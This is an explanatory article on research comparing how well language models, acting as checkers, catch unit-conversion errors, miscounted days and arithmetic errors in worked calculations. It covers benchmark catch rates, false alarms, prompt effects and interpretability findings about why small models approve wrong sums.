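# How well language models catch unit-conversion slips and miscounted days, compared with arithmetic slips

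## The three kinds of slip and how catching them is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work out a quantity from a description in words and check a calculation that a person or another model has written. The writer of a calculation may get the arithmetic wrong, or may do correct arithmetic on a wrong number after using the wrong conversion factor or miscounting the days between two dates. Researchers disagree about which of these errors models are most likely to miss. Some point to unit and date errors, where every written line still looks right, some to arithmetic errors, and some to any error that depends on a fact not stated in the text.

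A small problem shows the difference. A pump delivers 2.5 US gallons a day from 3 March to 17 April, both days included. How many litres does it deliver in total? The pump runs for 29 days in March and 17 in April, so it delivers 115 gallons over 46 days. A US gallon is 3.785 litres, which gives 435 litres. Here is that solution next to three flawed versions of it.

| | Correct | Arithmetic slip | Unit-conversion slip | Miscounted days |
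|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 29 + 17 = 46 | 29 + 17 = 46 | 29 + 17 = 46 | 28 + 17 = 45 |
| Gallons | 46 × 2.5 = 115 | 46 × 2.5 = 105 | 46 × 2.5 = 115 | 45 × 2.5 = 112.5 |
| Litres | 115 × 3.785 = 435 | 105 × 3.785 = 397 | 115 × 4.546 = 523 | 112.5 × 3.785 = 426 |
| Error in the answer | none | −9% | +20% | −2% |

An arithmetic slip is a written calculation with a wrong result, here 46 × 2.5 = 105. In a unit-conversion slip, the arithmetic is correct, but the solution uses a wrong or inverted conversion factor, omits the factor, or carries a value forward in the wrong unit. The solution in the table multiplies by 4.546, the number of litres in a British gallon. Miscounted days are wrong calendar counts of days, weeks or months. The 28 in the last column comes from subtracting 3 from 31, which leaves out 3 March itself.

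Recomputation means redoing each step in a column using only the numbers written there. In the arithmetic column, this exposes a false line, since 46 × 2.5 is 115, not 105. The line below passes because 105 × 3.785 is 397. Every line in the unit column passes, since 29 + 17 is 46, 46 × 2.5 is 115 and 115 × 4.546 is 523. The day column also passes, since 28 + 17 is 45, 45 × 2.5 is 112.5 and 112.5 × 3.785 is 426. Writing out where the 28 came from would not help, because the line would read 31 − 3 = 28, which is true, while the problem needs a count of 31 − 3 + 1.

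Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, sorted the errors in school-style word problems into nine types and located each by its place in the equation. A calculation error is in the result, on the right-hand side, while a unit-conversion or counting error is in one of the numbers used to calculate it, on the left. Recomputing the result takes the numbers on the left as given, so it can detect only errors on the right.

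To catch the 4.546, a checker has to know the size of the US gallon, and to catch the 28, it has to know the length of March. Neither fact appears in the problem or the solution. The problem does give the counting rule ("both days included"), but the checker still has to connect it with the 28.

The three errors also differ in size, for reasons unrelated to how hard each one is to spot. Confusing the gallons adds 20% however long the pump runs. Losing a day changes the result by 2% over 46 days, but by 14% over a week and about 0.3% over a year. An arithmetic slip can be any size. Size matters because a checker can sometimes reject a wrong answer just because it looks implausible. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a test built from medical physics calculations, measured how often this works. A rule that did no calculation and flagged any result outside the range of the central 95% of correct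 answers caught 37% of the wrong results. In that test, 85% of the errors moved the final result by 5% or more, so the pump's missing day, at 2%, would have been among the small ones.

### How conversions and day counts fail

The simplest conversion error is a wrong factor. In an example from Li and colleagues, the flawed solution converts a 2-hour walk to 2 × 50 = 100 minutes. With an inverted factor, the solution divides when it should multiply, so 115 gallons becomes 115 ÷ 3.785, or about 30 litres. When the conversion is omitted, only the unit label changes, so 115 gallons becomes 115 litres. Nusrat's catalogue of mistakes that a physicist might make includes several omitted conversions, such as a time in seconds used as though it were in hours, or body measurements left in millimetres in a formula that expects centimetres.

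Then there are units that share a name. NIST's *General Tables of Units of Measurement* (2026), a reference from the US standards agency, give these values among others:

| Name | Smaller unit | Larger unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallon | US, 3.785 L | British, 4.546 L | 20% |
| Mile | statute, 1.609 km | nautical, 1.852 km | 15% |
| Ton | short, 907 kg | long, 1,016 kg | 12% |
| Ounce (mass) | avoirdupois, 28.35 g | troy, 31.10 g | 10% |
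| Fluid ounce | British, 28.41 mL | US, 29.57 mL | 4% |

The British gallon is larger than the US gallon, but the British fluid ounce is smaller than the US one, because the British gallon contains 160 fluid ounces and the US gallon 128. A barrel is 31 gallons for the US federal tax on beer and 42 for crude oil. Someone who picks the wrong row of such a table gets a correct conversion factor for a unit that the problem did not mean. Whether this counts as an error depends on the wording. The UK's *Weights and Measures Act 1985* defines a gallon, with no adjective, as 4.54609 cubic decimetres (litres) and a ton as 2,240 pounds. If the pump problem did not include the word "US", 523 litres would be a correct answer in Britain.

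The most obvious mistakes in counting days concern whether to include the first and last dates. From 3 March to 17 April there are 46 days with both dates included, 45 with one and 44 with neither. Getting the length of a month wrong can produce the same error. A writer who means to include both dates but thinks March has 30 days also gets 28 + 17 = 45, so a reader cannot tell from the answer alone which mistake the writer made. Leap years affect any period that crosses the end of February. From 3 February to 17 March, both included, there are 43 days in an ordinary year and 44 in a leap year, so a problem that omits the year has no single answer.

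The remaining miscounts come from wording. "Within 14 days of 3 March" describes a stretch of time, while "14 days after 3 March" picks out a single date, and both require deciding whether 3 March is day one. *When periods begin and end*, a provision in English childcare regulations, counts the specified day in a period "beginning with" it but not in a period "within a specified number of days of" it. With 3 March as the specified day, a 14-day period ends on 16 March under the first rule and 17 March under the second. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the same one-day gap between time limits "beginning with" a date and those that run "after" it. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 6. Computing and Extending Time* sets conditions that the words "within 14 days" don't convey. It excludes the day of the triggering event, counts weekends and holidays, and includes the last day,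 but extends the period if that day is a weekend day or a legal holiday.

The counting errors that Li and colleagues used involve days, but a checker can spot them without a calendar because the examples are short lists. One solution counts Saturday and Sunday as one day, and another counts Sunday, Tuesday and Thursday as two.

### Catch rates and false alarms

A solver is a model that produces its own solution, and a checker is a model that judges a solution it is given. To test a checker, experimenters need flawed solutions whose errors they know exactly. They usually use planted errors, which they make by taking a correct solution and deliberately breaking it at one known step. Mistakes that solvers make unprompted are harder to use because they come in uneven numbers and someone has to diagnose each one. Li and colleagues had GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model at the time, plant errors under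 a separate rule for each type. It could change only the result of a step for a calculation error, and only the conversion for a unit error. Nusrat instead wrote code for each named mistake and planted only errors that pushed the final result outside a set tolerance, which was 1% for most of the calculations. In both studies, the later steps follow from the wrong value, as they do in the pump table.

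Planting a slip works only if the original problem has one right answer. Before finalizing the test, Nusrat compared two separately written programs for solving its problems and found five prompts that needed rewriting because they allowed more than one defensible method.

The catch rate is the share of flawed solutions that a checker judges to be wrong. A false alarm is a correct solution that it judges to be wrong. Neither figure means much without the other, because a checker that rejected everything without reading it would catch 50 out of 50 flawed solutions but also raise 50 false alarms on 50 correct ones. Mistral Large 3, an open model from the French company Mistral, came close to this when shown completed worksheets in Nusrat's test, flagging 96% of the flawed ones and 67% of the correct ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a catch rate only four points higher, at 100%, but flagged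 none of the correct worksheets.

Youden's J, a common way to combine the two figures, is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that rejects everything, accepts everything or guesses at random. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 1.00 on the worksheets and Mistral Large 3 scores 0.29. When Mistral Large 3 saw only the final results, its J fell to 0.05, well below the roughly 0.32 scored by the rule that did no calculation.

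Older results need particular care. The main test set of Li and colleagues consists of 1,800 solutions, all flawed, so a checker that always answered "wrong" would have detected every error. Their smaller test, with equal numbers of flawed and correct solutions, shows that this was a real danger with the models of the time. The open models called almost every solution correct when asked only for a verdict, but called most of them wrong when the prompt said the solution might contain errors. A few words in the prompt could therefore move the apparent catch rate from near the bottom of the scale to near the top without changing the model's ability to find errors.

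False alarms matter even more when errors are rare. Suppose a checker receives 10,000 calculations, 100 of which are wrong. With Mistral Large 3's rates on the worksheets, it would flag 96 of the wrong ones and about 6,700 of the right ones. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which caught 99% of wrong results with 4% false alarms when given only the results, would raise about four false alarms for every error it caught. Claude Fable 5.1 raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 75 correct worksheets, and a true false-alarm rate as high as 4.8% would be consistent with that result.

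A false alarm can't be assigned to a kind of slip, because the solution contains no error, so a table of catch rates by kind leaves false alarms out. In such a table, a checker that flags every conversion as wrong will score very well on unit slips, even though it can't tell right conversions from wrong ones. A fair comparison pairs each solution containing a wrong conversion with a correct solution containing the same conversion done properly, and does the same for day counts.

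A model can correctly reject a flawed worksheet for the wrong reason. Mistral Large 3 rejected 144 of the 150 flawed worksheets it was given, but it named the first wrong step in only 97 and gave an acceptable corrected value in 46. Its success rate is therefore 96%, 65% or 31%, depending on which of these a study counts.

### Judging, continuing and solving afresh

Studies of how language models handle flawed calculations use at least three different tasks, but their results often appear side by side as if they measured one ability.

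Catch rates describe how well a checker judges finished solutions. The checker sees the full pump calculation, including the answer, and says whether it is right. A variant hides the working and shows only "435 litres". With no steps to recompute, the checker has to work out its own figure and compare, so it can make mistakes of its own. In Nusrat's test, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, raised false alarms on 5% of correct worksheets but on 39% of correct results shown alone. Its catch rate also rose, from 82% to 96%, so a reader who saw only the catch rate would conclude that hiding the working had made it a better checker.

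In the continuation task, a model receives the opening steps of a solution, one of them flawed, and must finish it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models this way on school word problems. In one example, the opening step claims that 9 × 4 = 15. They scored only the final answer, so a model gets full marks if it uses 36 instead of 15 without comment, and none if it points out the error but then gets the answer wrong. Their "UnitConversion" condition also differs from a unit-conversion slip as defined above, because it restates a quantity in another unit and keeps the mathematics valid. For example, 8 × 30 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy to the false arithmetic, and even midsized models lost more than 5% to the changed units. The second figure measures how well a model handles an awkward but correct step,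 rather than whether it catches an error.

In solving afresh, the model gets only the question about the pump, with no flawed solution, and the experimenters see whether it makes a slip of its own. A model that solves problems well may still be poor at checking solutions. In Nusrat's test, which built all its tasks from the same kinds of calculation, Mistral Large 3 solved 85% of the problems and gpt-oss-20b solved 77%. But gpt-oss-20b was much better at checking worksheets, with a J of 0.77, compared with 0.29 for Mistral Large 3.

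## The view that unit and calendar slips escape because the written sums are right

In the pump example, redoing the sums exposes the error in 46 × 2.5 = 105 but not the one in 115 × 4.546 = 523. The second line also looks like a correct conversion, since it multiplies gallons by a factor with three decimal places to get litres. Nothing else in the solution contradicts it, and nothing in the line prompts a checker to think about the size of a US gallon.

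The argument that unit and calendar slips escape more often than arithmetic slips rests on four claims:

1. A checker judges a step mainly by redoing the sum and by how closely the step resembles correct ones.
2. Unit-conversion slips and miscounted days pass both tests.
3. Only a fact that neither the problem nor the solution states can show that they are wrong.
4. A checker seldom recalls that fact without a prompt.

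These slips survive recomputation by definition. Catching a wrong conversion factor also requires outside knowledge, unless the answer is wildly implausible. Other slips require less. If a solution gives its answer in seconds when the problem asks for minutes, a careful reader can see the mismatch from the page alone. The pump's missing day falls in between, because a solution that writes out 31 − 3 = 28 already includes the length of March, so the checker only has to apply the counting rule.

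Experiments on how checkers reach a verdict give little support to the idea that they redo the sums. There is little evidence on whether they recall a missing fact unprompted, and most of it is indirect.

### Altered units in half-finished solutions

*Fragile Thoughts*, which Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal posted in February 2026 and revised in March, compares arithmetic and unit changes. In its continuation task, 13 models finished problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, once from correct opening steps and once from altered ones. Each type of alteration was tested on 100 problems. The table shows the change in the share of correct final answers, in percentage points.

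| Model | After false arithmetic | After changed units |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −35 | −7 |
| Ministral 8B | −29 | −6 |
| GPT 4o-mini | −25 | −20 |
| Mistral Large | −8 | −1 |
| GPT 5.2 | −7 | −8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −6 | −6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −5 | −5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4 | −3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3 | −7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 |
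| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 |
| Mean | −18 | −9 |

On average, models lost about twice as many points after false arithmetic as after changed units, the reverse of what the view predicts. But the average mostly reflects the top five rows. Those models, four with 8 billion parameters or fewer plus GPT 4o-mini, lost an average of 41 points after false arithmetic and 15 after changed units. The other eight lost about 4 points in both conditions. Among these, Qwen3 235B lost more after changed units and Mistral Large lost more after false arithmetic, but with 100 problems per condition, those differences could easily be chance.

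Small models may do badly after false arithmetic because they tend to copy numbers from the text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong statement of the answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong statement 63% to 100% of the time, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time. Copying fits the pattern in the table but can't fully explain it. Corrupting the last steps of a solution lowered one 3-billion-parameter model's score by 76 points when those steps included a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. The false equations in *Fragile Thoughts* were in the middle of the working, yet they still lowered the scores of models of about that size by more than 50 points. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?*, models that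 reason at length before answering usually recovered from disturbances planted in their own reasoning, and larger models did so more reliably.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that larger size helps models less with unit changes than with false arithmetic. They measured robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it. With each tenfold increase in parameters, robustness rose by about 0.19 for arithmetic and 0.07 for units. But the small models had much less room to improve on units. Gemma 3 4B kept 87% of its accuracy after the unit changes and only 41% after the false arithmetic, so a smaller gain on units was almost inevitable. The researchers also had to guess the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. One version of their abstract gives a loss of 20–30% from unit changes even for the largest models, but none of the eight larger models in the table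 lost more than 8 points.

They nevertheless consider unit errors particularly insidious. Arithmetic errors often lead a model to verify a step or backtrack, they write, whereas unit errors "frequently cascade silently". In their example, a man takes 10 minutes to wash four windows and has 64 to wash. The original solution gives 160 minutes, but the altered step gives 9,600 seconds. GPT 4o-mini recalculated the 160 minutes, converted them back to seconds and answered 9,600, although the answer should have been in minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a homework problem in which 10,800 seconds had replaced 180 minutes. It called the figure incorrect, went back to minutes and got the right answer.

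These examples illustrate the claim, but they don't show how often it holds. In a problem about buttons, GPT 4o-mini also carried over a false sum, 42 + 14 = 54, without comment and answered 27 instead of 28.

A more basic objection is that the altered unit steps were true. A checker should accept 10,800 seconds for 180 minutes, so by that standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised a false alarm, even though the continuation task counts its response as a success. GPT 4o-mini had the right length of time in the wrong unit. The losses therefore show how well a model keeps track of units. To test whether it notices a false conversion factor, experimenters would need a step such as 240 ÷ 100 = 2.4 hours, where the division is correct but the number of minutes in an hour is wrong.

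The average loss of 9 points may be too high even as a measure of keeping track of units. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal themselves urge caution because many of the questions don't specify a unit. A model that answers "How long will it take?" with 14,400 seconds instead of 4 hours is correct, but the answer key contains a single whole number, so the scoring counts the reply as wrong.

### Whether checkers redo the sums

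*Fragile Thoughts* doesn't test whether slips escape because the steps look correct, so that view depends on evidence about how checkers work. They often don't go through a solution line by line. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine reasoning models 1,001 mathematics solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. The faults included missing steps, steps in the wrong order, circular arguments, and reliance on a premise that the problem no longer contained. OpenAI's o1 marked down only 25% of the solutions, while Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, marked down 83%. When the answer was also wrong, every model marked down at least 97%.

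None of these flaws was a false sum, so the low scores alone don't show that the models had skipped the arithmetic. Their written reasoning shows that, in a substantial share of cases, they solved the problem themselves and compared answers. Sun and colleagues then took faulty solutions that four open models had approved and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed between 50% and 87% of their verdicts.

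This counts against the view. A checker that solves the pump problem itself has to convert gallons to litres, so it has to use the conversion factor that was supposed to be so hard to recall. If it uses 3.785, it gets 435 and rejects the solution's 523 without examining the 4.546. It would reject the arithmetic slip in the same way.

The 97% figure doesn't show how well models catch conversion slips, however. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong solutions under instructions to include any plausible error, and the results don't separate unit slips from other mistakes. Some of the wrong solutions may also have been easy to spot from their style. When Sun and colleagues had Gemini imitate the style of the originals, five models caught between 89% and 99.6% of the new wrong solutions.

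Solving afresh also fails if the checker makes the same slip as the writer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions and found that the checkers tended to write their own reference solutions. On hard problems, 39% of rejections of correct solutions involved a mistake in the checker's reference. Those mistakes led to rejections because the checker's answer differed from the writer's. If both believe that March has 30 days, their answers will agree and the checker will approve a wrong count. So the view can still hold in a narrower form, that unit and calendar slips escape when the checker is prone to them too.

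### When the whole solution agrees with a wrong answer

The other half of the first claim, that checkers accept wrong work because it resembles correct work, has better support. In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the two models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, while strong ones make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason coherently from it. Using a wrong conversion factor consistently through the rest of a solution would be a mistake of the second kind. The comparison covered only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, which makes it less likely that the strong models' errors came from harder questions. But the checker may still have shared the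 strong model's misunderstanding and reached the same wrong answer.

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (September 2026), Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested consistency by editing solutions directly. They audited a metric that counts a model's solution as a success only if the answer is right and another language model, acting as judge, approves the reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to competition and exam problems and made four flawed copies of each. The first changed a number somewhere in the middle, the second left out the last quarter of the reasoning, and the third changed only the final answer. The fourth replaced the correct answer with the same wrong value everywhere it appeared, so that the working supported the wrong result. Three models judged each version three times, and the majority decided. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge accepted.

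| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning removed | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed everywhere | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Two of the judges accepted wrong answers more often when the working agreed with the answer. The acceptance rate rose by 7 percentage points for V4-Flash and by 20 points for Qwen3.6, which accepted more than half of these answers. For R1-distill, it fell by 9 points. R1-distill is an 8-billion-parameter model and the judge that the metric's designers used, but it was lenient with wrong answers of every sort and often inconsistent. Its verdicts were split on 22% of the unaltered solutions for which it gave all three.

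The advantage was smaller than the view might suggest. V4-Flash still rejected three-quarters of the consistent wrong answers. The size of the error also made a large difference. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of consistent wrong answers within 1% of the correct value, but 26% of those more than double it. V4-Flash accepted 34% and 9%. This suggests that a year-long count that misses a day would pass more often than a calculation that treats minutes as hours, even though the later sums are correct in both.

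Unlike a unit slip, the edit also leaves a wrong sum that judges can find by recomputing it. Changing 435 to 453 throughout the pump solution, for example, would leave the line 115 × 3.785 = 453, while using the British gallon would leave every sum correct. Qwen3.6 approved most of the edited solutions even though they gave the judges more to find than a unit slip would.

This helps explain how a unit slip could escape, but it doesn't show that an arithmetic slip would be any easier to catch. Changing a number in the middle of a solution left acceptance rates almost unchanged. If the judges had been redoing the sums, they should have noticed many of those changes. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether each changed number mattered to the steps after it, so some of the edits may have been trivial. Still, the view depends on checkers catching arithmetic slips by recomputing, and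 these judges showed little sign of recomputing when the final answer stayed correct.

If models generally lean towards accepting answers, they would be more likely to miss any slip that leaves no contradiction behind. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, about 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many wrong answers the judges saw, and it covers answers with every kind of mistake.

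### Recalling a conversion factor unprompted

Some checking systems mention units in their instructions. The checker in *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) has to verify that the answer is in the requested unit and of a reasonable size, which typically catches confusions such as hours for minutes. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) uses separate prompts for different kinds of error, including one for checking the units in each step and another for checking the facts. If a checker with such a prompt catches a wrong factor, that is little evidence of what it would have recalled unprompted. Not every prompt about units will help, either. The pump solution with the British gallon gives its answer in litres, as requested, and 523 litres is a reasonable size, so it would pass the check in *Think Again or Think Longer?*.

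The judges in the audit had a more general prompt, which listed calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors, omissions and anything else, but did not mention units. A direct test of the claim about recall would run both kinds of prompt on the same wrong conversion factors, and on correct ones to count false alarms.

Results from medicine count against the view, though the task was different. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted eight types of fault in the work of clinical AI agents and measured how well language models could tell faulty work from sound work. In one judging condition, scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 for wrong units, doses, patient identifiers and clinical codes, but only from 0.45 to 0.74 for missing steps and misused clinical evidence. The researchers had predicted that missing actions would be easier to detect than wrong values.

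A wrong unit in a patient's notes may be easier to catch than a wrong gallon, because the judge can sometimes check the value against the patient's record without having to remember anything. Even so, when the researchers reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had called the agent's work safe, they found nine in which the judge's own explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

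## The view that arithmetic slips are harder to catch

Common conversion factors, such as 60 minutes in an hour, 12 inches in a foot and 1,000 grams in a kilogram, appear very often in the text that language models learn from. A solution that gives an hour 100 minutes contradicts a fact repeated many thousands of times in that text, so the mistake can stand out without any calculation. Few products of multi-digit numbers appear often enough to become familiar, because there are 4,095 ways to pair two two-digit whole numbers and more than 400,000 ways to pair two three-digit ones. A wrong product looks much like a right one, so a checker has to do the multiplication to tell them apart.

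If checkers recall facts more readily than they redo sums, they will catch unit-conversion slips more often than arithmetic slips. The previous view is based on the assumption that checkers readily redo sums but seldom recall facts that nobody has mentioned.

The argument works well for "1 hour = 100 minutes", which is wrong wherever it appears, and it also works for 46 × 2.5 = 105. Neither 105 nor the correct 115 is familiar as the product of those numbers, and a rough estimate such as 40 × 2.5 = 100 doesn't help much in ruling out 105.

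The view that arithmetic slips are harder to catch fails when a solution uses the British gallon in a problem about US gallons. The British figure of 4.546 litres is correct in British text, so a model has seen it often, and that familiarity makes the error harder to notice. The line 115 × 4.546 = 523 is wrong only because the problem specifies US gallons earlier. The view also doesn't cover omitted conversions, which leave no false factor to recognise.

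The argument therefore separates familiar facts from unfamiliar ones, and either kind of slip can involve either kind of fact. For example, 7 × 8 = 54 is an arithmetic slip, but it contradicts a familiar fact from the multiplication table. Even unfamiliar products take more than patient calculation for a language model. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) lists several rival explanations of why models get sums wrong, including reliance on patterns instead of procedures and the way models split numbers into pieces. Its own hypothesis is that models lose precision when a task contains many similar pieces of text. Recalling that an hour has 60 minutes avoids most of these difficulties.

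### Nine kinds of error in 1,800 solutions

The best-known evidence for this ranking comes from Li and colleagues, who tested models released in 2023. They took problems from GSM8K and from MathQA, a harder collection of exam questions, and had GPT-4 insert one error into each correct solution. They used nine types of error: calculation errors, counting errors, unit-conversion errors, a number miscopied from the problem, a number miscopied from an earlier step, a wrong operator, a wrong formula, a missing step and an invented detail. Each type had 100 solutions from each collection, for a total of 1,800. Human reviewers checked 180 of them and found that 92.5% followed the rules for their type.

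The models had four tasks: say whether a solution contained an error, find the first wrong step, name the type of error, and correct it. The last three tasks also required a verdict on the whole solution, so each task produced a catch rate. Every figure below is the average of eight catch rates, one for each task on each of two collections.

| Model | Calculation | Counting | Unit conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
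| GPT-4 | 68% | 96% | 99% |
| GLM-4 | 47% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 52% | 35% |
| Gemini Pro | 13% | 31% | 21% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 68% | 53% | 54% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 27% | 26% | 23% |
| Mean | 43% | 57% | 54% |

GPT-4 and GLM-4, the two strongest models, caught calculation errors less often than any of the other eight types of error. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal that false arithmetic prompts a model to check its steps while wrong units go unnoticed. But not every model followed this pattern. GPT-3.5 did about equally badly on calculation and unit conversion, and LLaMA-2-7B did better on calculation than on unit conversion.

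Li and colleagues speculate that the weaker models did poorly on unit conversion because they had stored less general knowledge. This fits the argument from familiar factors, which holds that a model can detect a false conversion factor only if it has learned the true one, and that learning it helps with unit slips but not with arithmetic slips. They didn't test the idea, though, and GPT-3.5 had presumably learned how many minutes there are in an hour.

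When GPT-4 only had to say whether a solution was right, it caught 61% of calculation errors and 98% of unit errors in GSM8K, and 66% and 98% in MathQA, so the gap between them does not come from averaging. Hints in the prompt don't explain this gap either. The prompt for naming error types listed several correct conversion factors, such as 12 inches in a foot, which could have helped with unit errors, but the prompt for the plain verdict did not.

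The study also reports a score of 26.3% for calculation errors. This score averages all six models' success at detecting, locating, naming and correcting the errors, so it is not a catch rate. The same average was about 34% for counting and unit-conversion errors and 45.6% for invented details, the easiest type.

All 1,800 solutions in the main test were flawed, so GPT-4 could have scored 99% on unit errors by rejecting every conversion. The smaller, balanced test makes that unlikely. It reports F1 scores, which here combine the share of correct solutions a model accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. With a prompt asking for a verdict and an explanation, GPT-4 scored 0.76 on the GSM8K calculation set and 0.90 on the unit set. If its catch rates were the same as in the main test, those scores imply false alarms on roughly 15% of the correct solutions in each set. Youden's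 J would then be a little under 0.5 for calculation and about 0.8 for unit conversion, which is still a large gap.

The 96% for counting is weak evidence about the pump's missing day, because the errors tested were miscounts of short lists of named days. Over six versions of the naming prompt, GPT-4 also labelled 256 of 600 GSM8K counting errors as calculation errors and only 234 as counting errors. A study that let a model sort errors into types could therefore report many miscounts as arithmetic errors.

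### Noticing a false sum and correcting it

GPT-4 often missed the calculation errors in the GSM8K solutions but could usually correct the ones it noticed. When asked to correct the solutions, it rejected 59% of them and gave the right answer for 58%.

The reply format may have contributed. The prompts asked for a verdict before an explanation or correction, so GPT-4 had to judge 46 × 2.5 = 105 before it could write out the multiplication. Under those conditions, a model can recognise a false conversion factor more easily than it can check an unfamiliar product. The later steps of a solution also seem to have made errors harder to notice. Models identified and corrected errors more often when Li and colleagues cut solutions off at the wrong step than when the solutions continued to an answer.

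Telling the models which type of error to look for raised their correction rates by 47.9% on average, mostly because the weaker models improved. On GSM8K, Gemini Pro's correction rate rose from 12% to 84%, while GPT-4's rose from 90% to 92%. The hint also revealed that the solution contained an error, so part of the gain came from the models not having to detect one.

Two features of the planted errors weaken the comparison. First, GPT-4 wrote most of them. On 300 solutions with errors planted by GLM-4 instead, GPT-4 caught 82% of calculation errors and 98% of unit errors, so its gap fell from 31 points to 16. Second, the rules for planting errors didn't keep the types of error similar in size. For one problem with a correct answer of 56 minutes, the researchers' example of a calculation error gave 55, while the unit error gave 49.3 and the counting error gave 84. A checker that rejected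 implausible answers would be most likely to miss the 55 because it is closest to the correct answer, whatever kind of slip had caused it.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) asked models to point to the first wrong step in real students' solutions, and its results show no sign of a gap between calculation and unit-conversion mistakes. Both kinds appeared about evenly across the range of guesses, from far too early to far too late, while models tended to place misunderstandings of the question later than they occurred. But this measures how far off a guess was, so models could still have missed calculation mistakes more often than unit-conversion mistakes, or the reverse.

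### Checking before computing

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked inside small models to find out why they can add correctly and still approve a wrong sum. The study tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. A typical solution stated that 5 + 8 = 13 and concluded that Jane had 13 apples. The model then had to complete a sentence saying whether the reasoning was valid.

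The planted errors were in the sum, the conclusion, or both. With an error only in the sum, the solution reads "5 + 8 = 16" but still gives Jane 13 apples. With the same error in both places, the solution also gives her 16 apples. The table shows how often each model was right about both a flawed solution and its correct counterpart, so a model that rejected everything would score zero.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in sum and conclusion |
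|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 41% |

All four models gave the correct sum every time when they completed the equation themselves. They answered 13 for 5 + 8, but mostly approved an answer of 16 if the solution repeated it.

To find the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared each model's internal activity on flawed and correct solutions and estimated which connections changed the verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the verdict. These models process text in 28 or 32 layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information between different places in the text. Many of the important connections ran through what the researchers call consistency heads, which compare the result of the sum with the number in the conclusion. When the two numbers are 16 and 13,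 such a head responds strongly to the matching first digits but not to the second ones. When both are 16 or both are 13, it responds strongly to both pairs of digits.

They then tested whether these heads controlled the verdict. They gave the models solutions with the same error in both places and replaced the activity of two to six consistency heads with activity recorded when only the sum was wrong. The models' accuracy rose significantly, although the text still contained no mismatch.

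To find out why the models didn't use the sums they could do, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct sum from a model's internal state at each layer. The probes succeeded reliably only in the higher layers, while the consistency heads were in the lower and middle ones (layers 12 and 13 in Qwen2.5-1.5B). This broadly agrees with *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), whose error-detecting probes stayed near chance until about layer 15. Activity passes from lower layers to higher ones, so the consistency heads can't use a sum that is computed above them, and the model compares 16 with 16 before it has worked out 13.

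The study shows that checking comes before computing, but it doesn't explain why training produces that order. One plausible reason is that matching two printed numbers takes less processing than adding. The order also doesn't fully explain the differences between the models. Phi-3-Mini caught the most repeated errors, and probes could already read the sum fairly well in its middle layers. But probes also had some success in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which caught the fewest.

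Feeding activity from a later layer back into an earlier one gave the strongest support for the explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers took the activity of layer 22 at the first digit of the stated sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked loss on solutions where only the sum was wrong. Similar changes produced large gains in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini, and a smaller gain in Llama-3.2-3B.

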